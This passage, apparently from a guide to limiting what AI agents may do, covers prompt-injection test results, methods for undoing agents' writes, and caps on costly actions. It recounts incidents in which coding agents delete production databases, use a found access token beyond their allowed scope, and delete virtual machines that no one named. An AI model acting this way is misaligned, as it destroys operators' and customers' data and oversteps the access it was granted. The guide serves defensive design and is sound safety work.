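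A research agent may trigger more approval requests than the benign runs did. Treating web visits as ordinary reads removes only 13 approval points from those runs, so they can't have contained many web visits that the guard would pause. An agent that opens 50 pages after reading a customer's email could trigger 50 requests if its list of allowed destinations is empty, as it was in the replay. The shop would need a short list of allowed destinations or a separate session for web research.

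All the runs also came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer model would make different calls and resist different attacks. Nobody reran the agents with the guard in place, so the replay can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions or what the agent would have done next. The comparison also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that had no clear link to one action, and the guard may have done better or worse on those.

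### How often models follow planted instructions

These precautions would matter less if models almost never obeyed hostile text. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic commissioned the tests and published the results, but didn't see the scenarios beforehand. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

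| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review replace most human approvals with an automatic check. In Codex, the check coincided with a drop of more than two thirds in successful attacks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack even without the check, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness.

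Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, ten times each, and repeats of the same scenario are not independent tests. If each scenario counts as one test, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack could succeed is about 4%. Trajectory Labs also prepared the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models in the table, as a determined attacker would.

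The tests also left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, which affect real deployments, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a high one.

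Newer tests have less reassuring results. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack other models, including several of Google's own. The agents could see how the target responded, exchange notes and revise their text, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Each of the 100 scenarios had a harmless goal, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's vital signs, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising a dangerous action.

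The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87 of the 100 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, and in 66 when they had all 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each withstood it in only one. When three weaker Gemini models did the attacking, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attack in all 100 scenarios at 150 attempts, so an operator should not assume that a good test result will still hold once stronger attackers appear.

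Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google places around its models, so a finished product should resist attacks better. Real attackers also seldom see how a stranger's agent responds. But an attacker can buy the same product, test attacks in his own account and send only the version that works.

*FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a security firm with a commercial interest in the problem, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attack success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models that were also in the Trajectory Labs tests, Claude Opus 5 (10.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (33.3%), both did worse here. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks, attacks and reasoning settings differed, but they do show that a model has no single rate of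 resistance that an operator could rely on.

When Anthropic published its results, Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation. He accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report of an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, though it relied on deceptive files rather than planted instructions.

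His preference suits stage 3 well, because an operator can often remove one part of the trifecta and the agent can still do its job. The shop's agent can answer most questions about parcels with one fixed query and one courier's tracking service. It doesn't need the open web while it reads customers' emails, and the query doesn't need to return their phone numbers.

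## Writes that can be undone

The shop's agent can now find a parcel, but a clerk still has to write the reply, raise the ticket's priority and correct the order number the customer mistyped. At stage 4 the agent does this work itself, provided it can restore the earlier state if it makes a mistake.

### What stage 4 permits

| Permitted | Forbidden | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Send it | The recipient may read it at once |
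| Put code changes on a branch, a separate line of work, and open a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept them | Merge the branch | Colleagues and automatic deployments start to rely on the merged code |
| Change a ticket's priority | Post a comment the customer can see | It has the same effect as sending a reply |
| Correct a record whose old versions the system keeps | Delete a record that nobody has saved | Nothing remains to restore |
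| Prepare a refund | Pay it | Getting the money back depends on the customer |

These limits assume that a change affects only the record, which often isn't true. Closing a ticket may email a satisfaction survey to the customer, and pushing a branch may start a job that publishes a preview of the website. A pull request in a public repository is visible to everyone as soon as the agent opens it. Before placing a tool at stage 4, an operator should list what each change triggers, then either disable those effects for the agent or move the tool to stage 5.

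The operator also has to provide a way to undo the change, since the agent's software may not include one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep their memory between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Drafts, version histories and snapshots

The simplest method is for the agent to stop before the step that has lasting effects. For example, the agent saves a reply as a draft, and a clerk reads it and sends it from their own account. The clerk can undo the agent's work by deleting the draft, but has to spend time on every message. If the mail service has a single permission for saving and sending drafts, the harness has to block the send function.

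A system with version history keeps the old versions of a record when it saves a new one. To undo a change, the agent saves the last good version again as the newest. This requires little beyond extra storage, but many systems delete old versions after a set time, and the history may leave out attachments or access rights. The agent shouldn't have permission to delete the history, because it could then delete the versions needed for recovery.

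Where a system keeps no history, the harness can take a snapshot:

1. It copies the record to a place the agent can't write to.
2. It confirms that the copy is complete.
3. It lets the agent make the change.
4. If the change was wrong, it writes the copy back.

Snapshots need storage and slow down every write a little. They also go stale, because they lack anything a colleague adds to the record after step 1.

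### Database transactions and working copies

A database transaction groups several changes so that all of them take effect or none do. The agent opens the transaction, makes its changes, checks them, and then commits or rolls them back. In the usual setup, nobody else sees the changes before the commit, so a rollback doesn't affect other people's work.

The drawback is that the database usually locks the records until the transaction ends. Other users have to wait, and two transactions can deadlock, each permanently blocking the other. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction uses, so doubling the number makes deadlocks 16 times as frequent. An agent that spends two minutes thinking with a transaction open could block the shop's checkout for that long, so it should think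 first and open the transaction only for the writes.

A rollback also works only before the commit, which may come sooner than an operator expects. Waghmare and Sufi tested a SQLite database tool that committed each update before responding to the agent. When they issued a rollback command afterward, there was no open transaction to cancel.

For longer jobs, the agent can work on a copy. It creates a branch of the code or a duplicate of the document, makes its changes there and runs any tests. A person then compares the copy with the original and merges the changes they accept, or discards the copy if the work is bad. Reviewing the changes takes effort, and so does reconciling the two versions, which gets harder the longer the copy stays open while colleagues change the original.

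### Compensating actions in reverse order

None of these methods covers a task that spans several separate systems. Suppose the agent reserves a replacement kettle in the warehouse system, creates an unsent shipping order and adds a note to the ticket, and then learns that the kettle is damaged. Garcia-Molina and Salem's method for long transactions, the saga, suits this case:

1. Split the task into steps T1 to Tn, each of which is a complete transaction.
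2. Give each step a compensating step, C1 for T1 and so on, and store it before the step commits.
3. Run the steps in order.
4. If the task has to stop after step j, run Cj first and work back to C1.

The sequence matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The agent should cancel the shipping order before it releases the kettle, or the order will refer to stock that someone else can take.

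A compensating step reverses the saga's own change rather than restoring the old value. Garcia-Molina and Salem explain this with airline seats. Say a flight has 40 reservations, a saga adds one, and three other customers then book, bringing the total to 44. To cancel its reservation, the saga must subtract one, which leaves 43. If it wrote back the saved value of 40, the airline's count would be three too low.

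Sagas avoid long locks, but other people can see a half-finished task and act on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents' changes interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. The compensating steps can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends making them safe to repeat.

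*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. The system records what each agent did and why, how to compensate for it, and which operations depend on which. If one agent books a flight and another fails to book a hotel, the system uses the recorded dependencies to decide what to cancel. It keeps these records outside the models' context because a model may fail to account for an early booking later in a long task. The test cases include planning a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner, so they are better evidence of how well the system keeps a plan consistent than of how well it cancels real bookings.

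When a step fails, SagaLLM assumes that it had no effect and compensates for the steps before it. But *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. If a hotel took a booking and the connection then dropped, the system could cancel the traveller's flight but leave the hotel room booked. The agent should check for the booking before it decides what to undo.

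### An undo stack for cloud repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, where a bad repair can make an outage worse. It handles each attempt as follows:

1. One agent gets the sole right to make changes and records the current state.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands. The system puts each change on a stack, with the earlier state of whatever it altered.
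3. The system calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent works down the stack from the latest change to the earliest.

In one example, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Every permitted command must have a way to undo it. The system refuses a destructive command or replaces it with a recoverable one, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The shop could do the same by giving its agent an "archive" function and no "delete" function.

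Chen and colleagues tested the undo on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo each failed attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first removed the effects of the failed attempt. The sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents. Undoing a failed attempt before retrying probably still helps them, because a repair that starts from a damaged system has more to fix.

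The method protects only against damage that the severity score measures. If a command overwrote customers' addresses without triggering an alert, the score would stay the same and the system would keep the change. The method also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent writes at the same time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application keeps its own state or has interacted with outside systems.

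### Rewinding the agent and rewinding the world

Many agent products let users return to an earlier point in a session, which can make them think they have undone more than they have. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two parts. Its epistemic state is its context and the information it has gathered, which the software can always roll back by cutting off the end of the context. The world state is whatever the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of that is recoverable. If the shop's agent creates a ticket and a clerk then rewinds the conversation to before that point, the ticket still exists, but the agent's context no longer contains any record of creating it.

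The agent may then create the ticket again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem with payments. An agent transfers 500 dollars to Bob under a reference number it has made up, then crashes. Its software restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank uses that number to recognise duplicates, so it treats the second request as a new payment and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

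After a restore, an ordinary program would repeat its request exactly, and the bank would reject the duplicate. A language model may write the request a little differently each time, even at settings meant to make it consistent, so the bank may not recognize the duplicate. In tests with a simulated bank, an agent using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without a restore. Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated actions and related faults from 12 agent products and frameworks, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

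A rewind can also bring back a used approval. For example, a manager might give the agent a single-use token to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to when it received the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

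Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log, outside the agent, of its irreversible actions. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as a logged one, the agent would get the recorded result instead of running the action again. If the recipient or another important detail had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They had not yet built this defence, and they note that the second model could misjudge a call or be compromised by an attack.

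The same duplication can happen without a rewind, when a server makes a change but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 12 tasks normally and again with the confirmation removed, for 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the pairs where the normal run had succeeded. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate in 53.3% of runs. The main study used two small Llama models, but a follow-up with commercial models found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

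An idempotency key can prevent duplicates. It is a label attached to a request, and a server that has already received the label doesn't make the change again. In the three tasks whose servers supported keys, agents using them recovered every time. Six other servers ignored the keys and had no other protection, so duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of all runs with keys. An operator has to check that the service supports idempotency keys.

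The harness should create the idempotency key, for example from the ticket number and the step, because a model restored to an earlier state might generate a different one. The harness also needs its own log of the agent's writes, because rewinding the agent would otherwise erase its only record of what it would have to undo.

### Looking for an inverse before allowing a call

STRATUS relies on a rule that every command must have an undo. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead search for one each time an agent proposes a change:

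1. A person lists in advance which tool can reverse each tool that changes data, under what conditions and with what loss.
2. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR uses the list and the current data to assemble a sequence of undo steps.
3. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, compensation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible or external effect scores 0.
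4. The sequence takes the score of its weakest step.
5. POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

A sequence whose steps score 0.99 and 0.81 therefore scores 0.81 and passes. Adding one irreversible step lowers the sequence's score to 0, however safe the other steps are.

Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The table compares each model's average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the check.

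| Setting | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

The airline gains went to the weaker models, while the two models that scored best without the check did worse with it. One explanation is that weak models make many wrong changes, so refusing changes of any kind raises their score. In a test that supports this, Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline list has none, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so the results don't show that the search adds anything to a simple ban on writing.

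The retail losses probably occurred because POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers have good reason to request. A low reversibility score is a reason to ask a person, but a shop whose agent refuses every return will lose customers.

POLAR also never runs the undo sequence it finds. A tool listed as reversing another may not fully undo its effects, and only a test can reveal that.

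### Undoing one edit in three ways

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi published controlled tests of recovery from agents' edits. For text files, they compared three methods: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, and a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change.

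Suppose the shop's returns page has three paragraphs. The agent wrongly changes the return period in paragraph one from 30 days to 14. An hour later, a colleague corrects the refund time in paragraph three from ten days to five. The shop then discovers the agent's mistake.

| | Paragraph one | Paragraph two | Paragraph three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 days to return | Keep the receipt | Refund in ten days |
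| After both edits | 14 days to return | Keep the receipt | Refund in five days |
| Restore the whole file | 30 days to return | Keep the receipt | Refund in ten days |
| Restore only if unchanged | 14 days to return | Keep the receipt | Refund in five days |
| Three-way merge | 30 days to return | Keep the receipt | Refund in five days |

Restoring the whole file fixes the agent's mistake but also erases the colleague's correction without warning. The cautious method stops when it detects the later edit. This preserves the colleague's work, but customers keep seeing the wrong return period until a person steps in. The merge identifies the agent's change, which is limited to paragraph one, and reverses only that.

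Waghmare and Sufi's results follow this pattern. They combined four kinds of text file with four situations and the three methods, which gave 48 observations:

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Exact recovery | Exact recovery | Exact recovery |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work lost | Stops for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
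| Later edit on the same line | Later work lost | Stops for a person | Stops for a person |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit not allowed | Agent's edit not allowed | Agent's edit not allowed |

The four kinds of file differed only in their characters and line endings and gave the same result in every cell, so the table describes 12 distinct cases. Nobody edited a file while the recovery was running. One example is still enough to show that restoring a whole file can destroy someone's work.

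The merge was the best method here, but it compares text, not meaning, so someone should read the page afterward. If the colleague had written "refunds start after the 14 days above", the merge would have restored 30 days in paragraph one and left paragraph three contradicting it.

### Git, SQLite and browser drafts

Undoing an agent's commit in Git, the version-control program most programmers use, can lose information. Operators often assume that undoing one is easy because Git keeps every commit, or saved set of changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a command called a soft reset did undo an ordinary commit. When the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches, the same command restored the files and the branch but lost the markers of a merge in progress. A programmer who then commits again could record an ordinary change with no link to the other branch.

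Undoing "the last commit" also went wrong if a colleague had committed after the agent. It removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk. A check prevented this by stopping the undo if the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

In SQLite, the agent created a table and the undo deleted it. The undo left behind an internal table, which made the action compensable rather than restorable. More seriously, the tests found that when another user had added a row before the undo, deleting the table deleted that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an automatic before-and-after comparison would have reported a perfect recovery.

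A conditional update worked better for changed values. It restores the old value only if the record still contains the agent's value. In the tests, it reversed the agent's change and kept later edits to other rows. When someone had changed the same row, it left the newer value in place.

Browser agents can lose work without changing any saved record. If an agent closes a tab containing a clerk's half-written reply, whether the text can be recovered depends on the page and the browser. Waghmare and Sufi tested two drafts in each case, reopening the page either by its address or with the browser's command for restoring a closed tab.

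| Type of draft | Open the address again, any of the three browsers | Restore the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restore the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Full text | Lost |
| Text box, kept in temporary session storage | Lost | Full text | Lost |
| Text box, saved in the browser after every change | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Text box, saved only after the first edit | First edit only | Full text | First edit only |
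| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Only a page that saved every change protected the draft by both routes in all three browsers. Even that failed when Chromium or Firefox restarted with a different user profile. The tests controlled Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the difference may not come from the browser itself. Either way, a browser agent should work in its own window, and operators shouldn't treat closing a tab with unsaved text as harmless.

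### A test to run before calling a write reversible

An "undo" button or a matching delete function isn't enough evidence to place a tool at stage 4, so the operator should make a realistic change in a test copy of the system and answer four questions.

| Question | What to do | When the write fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who restores it? | Undo the change with the agent's own account | Only an administrator or an outside company can do it |
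| From what? | Find the saved state and compare every affected field, including attachments and access rights | The copy is incomplete, or the agent can delete it |
| For how long? | Repeat the undo shortly before the stated deadline | The history expires before anyone would notice a mistake |
| What happens to later work? | Have a colleague edit another part of the record, then the same part, and undo the agent's change each time | The undo erases either edit without warning |

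The deadline should depend on how quickly the shop finds mistakes. If a manager reviews the agent's tickets every Friday, a 24-hour history covers only the last day's changes. For the question about later work, stopping to ask a person is acceptable as long as a named person receives the request and can act on it.

The tester should also watch for messages that leave the system during the change or the undo. If restoring a ticket's old status emails the customer, the undo itself discloses information. The test should include one lost confirmation and one rewind of the agent, to check that the agent doesn't repeat the write in either case.

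For the shop's ticket tool, a passing record might read: "The agent can restore the previous priority from the ticket history for 90 days. If someone has changed the priority since the agent did, the harness stops and alerts the support manager." The shop should repeat the test when the ticket system changes, because a new notification or a shorter history could move the tool to stage 5 even if the agent stays the same.

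## Actions that are costly or impossible to undo

At stage 4, the shop's agent drafts replies and prepares refunds, and a clerk sends the replies and pays the refunds. At stage 5, the agent also does the sending and paying. Version history can't undo a sent message or a paid refund, so the shop has to limit the possible damage before the agent acts.

### Why some actions resist undoing

Most stage 5 actions fall into six kinds, though how hard an action is to reverse can depend on the circumstances.

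| Kind of action | What makes it hard to undo | When it is easier to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The recipient may have read, copied or forwarded the information | The message is still in an outgoing queue |
| Payment | The recipient has to agree to return the money | The provider hasn't processed it yet and allows cancellation |
| Destruction | No copy of the data survives | A recent copy exists where the deletion can't reach it |
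| Change of access rights | Someone may use a new right before anyone withdraws it | Logs show that nobody used it |
| Legal filing | It has legal effect, and withdrawing it takes a formal procedure | It is still an unsubmitted draft |
| Physical effect | Goods or machines have already moved | The warehouse hasn't started on the order |

A precaution that works for one kind of action may do nothing for another. A backup can restore deleted orders, but it can't make a leaked address private again. A 100-dollar limit caps the loss from a payment, but limiting the length of a message doesn't give similar protection, because a single sentence can disclose a diagnosis. If the agent makes a stranger an administrator for ten minutes, the stranger can copy the customer list and create a second account, and revoking the administrator rights won't remove the copy or the account.

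Whether a payment can be undone depends on timing. If the shop's payment provider processes refunds at six in the evening, a clerk can cancel a mistaken refund before then, but afterward has to ask the customer to return the money. The refund tool stays at stage 5 all day because the chance to cancel ends at six even if nobody has checked the refund.

Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the backup. If an agent deletes a shop's table of orders and can have the harness restore a saved copy, the deletion is restorable and belongs at stage 4. If only an administrator can restore last night's backup, the shop loses up to a day's orders and some of the administrator's time. If the only backup was on the deleted disk, the orders are gone. The agent's call is identical in all three cases, so a reviewer can't tell them apart by reading it.

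### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held those firms' records. Two of the companies involved have published accounts. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, wrote as the founder of PocketOS the day after the deletion. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Their accounts point to five decisions that determined what the agent could do:

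1. PocketOS created an access token for adding and removing web domains. The token covered everything in its Railway account.
2. PocketOS left the token in a file that the agent could read.
3. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, could run commands that contacted outside servers.
4. Railway let programs delete a volume, a virtual disk, immediately. Someone using its dashboard had 48 hours to cancel.
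5. PocketOS relied on backups that disappeared along with the volume.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a version of the service for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for a token, found the one for domains, and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

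When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the sequence of events, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's later explanation isn't a record of its reasoning.

Crane doesn't use these stages, but the setup he describes is roughly stage 4, with a routine task in a staging environment, a token he believed worked only for domains, and project rules against destructive commands. The agent was actually at stage 5 from the moment it could read the token. Even a token limited to domains would have put it at stage 5, because removing a live domain can cut customers off from the service.

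Crane and Abdelwahab differ on how much data survived, but both accounts can be true because Crane wrote before the recovery. Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old and that, after more than 30 hours, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

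*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes the credential as a key for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Abdelwahab, the better sources, both describe it as a Railway token.

The recovery came too late to prevent some of the harm. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

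### The shadow database, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a developer lost the live database of a personal website to Claude Opus 5. In the Reddit post quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer complains that the agent wiped everything within ten minutes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reconstructs the events from the developer's account:

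1. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase.
2. The developer let it run commands and repair the database's structure and contents on its own.
3. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare versions of the structure. It gave the live database's address as the "shadow database".
4. Prisma emptied that database and began rebuilding it from outdated files.

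A shadow database is a scratch copy in which Prisma replays earlier changes to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user has to supply a database address.

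The wipe affected all 22 tables, including those that held users, reviews and nearly 130 tool descriptions. Two tables vanished altogether because the outdated files didn't include them. A few minutes later the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that the database was destroyed. Backups and other sources restored most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

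Unlike Crane, this developer had knowingly given the agent access to production. Letting it repair the database's structure and contents unsupervised in effect treated it as a stage 4 agent, whose mistakes someone can fix. The developer also mentioned that older models had worked on the project without wiping anything. The agent was at stage 5, because it had full rights to the live database and there was no tested way to restore it. A reviewer who saw only the command's name might have placed it at stage 3, since comparing two structures sounds like reading.

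Two weeks earlier, the software engineer Bruno Lemos had lost a production database in a similar way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), he asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local tests. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup, which emptied the users table because the project's "test" address pointed to the live database. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that the agent couldn't restore a backup, but Lemos had made one by hand an hour before.

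OpenAI also investigated reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that the model typically tried to change the user's home folder setting to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when the model had full access and no sandbox.

In all these July cases, a setting that should have pointed to something disposable pointed to something real. An operator can guard against this by checking the target itself. For example, a cleanup script can look for a marker stored in the production database and exit if it finds one. Prisma 8 similarly records a version in each database and blocks any change planned for a different version.

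### Six controls, strongest first

| Control | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the capability out | Every use of it | Staff do that work themselves |
| Narrow the credential | Actions outside the permitted resources or operations | More credentials to set up and manage |
| Cap amount and rate | Large single losses and long runs of small ones | Legitimate requests wait on busy days |
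| Delay execution | Mistakes that someone notices in time | Slower service, and someone has to watch |
| Keep backups out of reach | Permanent loss of data | Storage, practice restores, and any changes since the last copy |
| Require approval of the named resource | Mistakes that the approver recognises | Staff time for every request |

The controls are ordered by how much they depend on someone noticing a problem. If the agent can't take an action at all, the shop is protected even when nobody is watching, whereas an approval request helps only if the approver reads it properly.

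**Leaving the capability out** requires closing every route to the action, including indirect ones. Crane doesn't mention a tool for deleting volumes, but the agent deleted one using a command line, a network connection and a readable token. Blocking its connection to Railway or hiding the token would have prevented this. Railway's MCP server offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's disk, and Abdelwahab concludes that an agent using it can't go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other route to Railway, such as a command line and an old token.

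In the Supabase case, the developer could have given the agent a copy of the database, and the same mistake would have wasted a few minutes. Prisma 8 removes the shadow database and has no command for resetting a database, so the mistake can't happen the same way. But as Madden acknowledges, no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

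A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's production volume, depending on what Railway's tokens allow. Crane writes that every token has full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment, but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have failed on a production volume. However, the token in this case was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services. If those included live services, it needed access to production, and Abdelwahab's description doesn't rule out that such a token could also delete production volumes. Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation is reasonable, because a token that can only change domains can't delete a volume.

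An account that could edit rows but not drop tables would probably have stopped Prisma from wiping the Supabase developer's database, but it would also have blocked the structural repairs the developer wanted. In Postgres, which Supabase uses, an account that owns a table can both restructure and drop it, so a person would have had to make those repairs from a separate account.

**Caps** would not have helped in either incident, because a single command did the damage each time. They suit payments, where each action has a price and the harness can add up the total.

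**A delay** before deletion would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, well inside the dashboard's 48-hour window. Railway has since applied the same delay to deletions requested by programs. Abdelwahab explains that a background process calculates when the deletion is due and marks the volume in the meantime. The agent should not be able to shorten the delay, and an alert should go to a person. A delay on deleting volumes wouldn't have helped the Supabase developer, because Prisma emptied the tables inside a database that kept running.

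**Backups** affected the outcome in both incidents. PocketOS could still recover its data from Railway's offsite copies, but Crane didn't know whether any usable copy existed. An operator should therefore practise restoring the data and time the process. The Supabase developer's backups covered only part of what was lost. A complete copy from an hour earlier would have limited the loss to that hour's changes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* covers another case in which the recovery copies were lost with the data. A tester can check for this risk by trying to delete a test backup with the agent's credentials.

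**Approval** works only if the request identifies what the action will affect. Crane wouldn't have known from a request to delete "volume 3d2c42fb" that this was his production database, and a request to run a comparison would have looked harmless to the Supabase developer. The harness should get the resource's name, environment and size from the provider, because the agent may be wrong about them. A useful request would be "Empty the production database, 22 tables, last changed two minutes ago."

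The harness also has to restrict the agent to the resource the person approved. 鹭羽 recounts a case from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 in which a user asked the model to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so it chose 5, 6 and 7, stopped their running programs and deleted working files. Checking the machine numbers would have blocked this.

Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or responding to a text message or email. An agent can type a name, so a message to a separate device is safer, provided the agent can't read it. Madden is sceptical of warnings because the error message often includes the option that overrides them, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Prisma 8 still has an override, but it allows only the destructive changes listed in the current plan.

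### What the refund limits are worth

Suppose the shop's agent pays 300 refunds a day, averaging 30 dollars each, for a total of 9,000 dollars. The harness rejects any refund above 100 dollars and blocks further refunds once the day's total reaches 12,000 dollars.

If 0.5% of refunds are wrong, that makes 1.5 a day on average. The average loss is 150 dollars a day if every wrong refund is for the full 100 dollars, and 45 dollars a day if wrong refunds are the average size of 30 dollars. If the mistakes are independent, the shop should expect five or more wrong refunds on about one day in fifty.

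The agent's errors shouldn't be assumed independent, because a single fault, such as a misread policy or a planted instruction, could make it refund every customer who writes in. At 100 dollars each, 120 refunds would reach the daily cap of 12,000 dollars. If someone finds the problem within a day, the loss is at most that amount, and less if some of the refunds were legitimate.

The table shows what changes without the limits. The runaway case is based on the agent paying a refund every two seconds for 24 hours.

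| Limits in force | Average daily loss at 0.5% wrong | Runaway found within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars each, 12,000 a day | At most 150 dollars | At most 12,000 dollars |
| 100 dollars each only | At most 150 dollars | Up to 4.32 million dollars |
| 12,000 dollars a day only | Up to 12,000 dollars, since one wrong refund could use the whole cap | At most 12,000 dollars |
| Neither | Limited only by the account's funds | Limited only by the account's funds |

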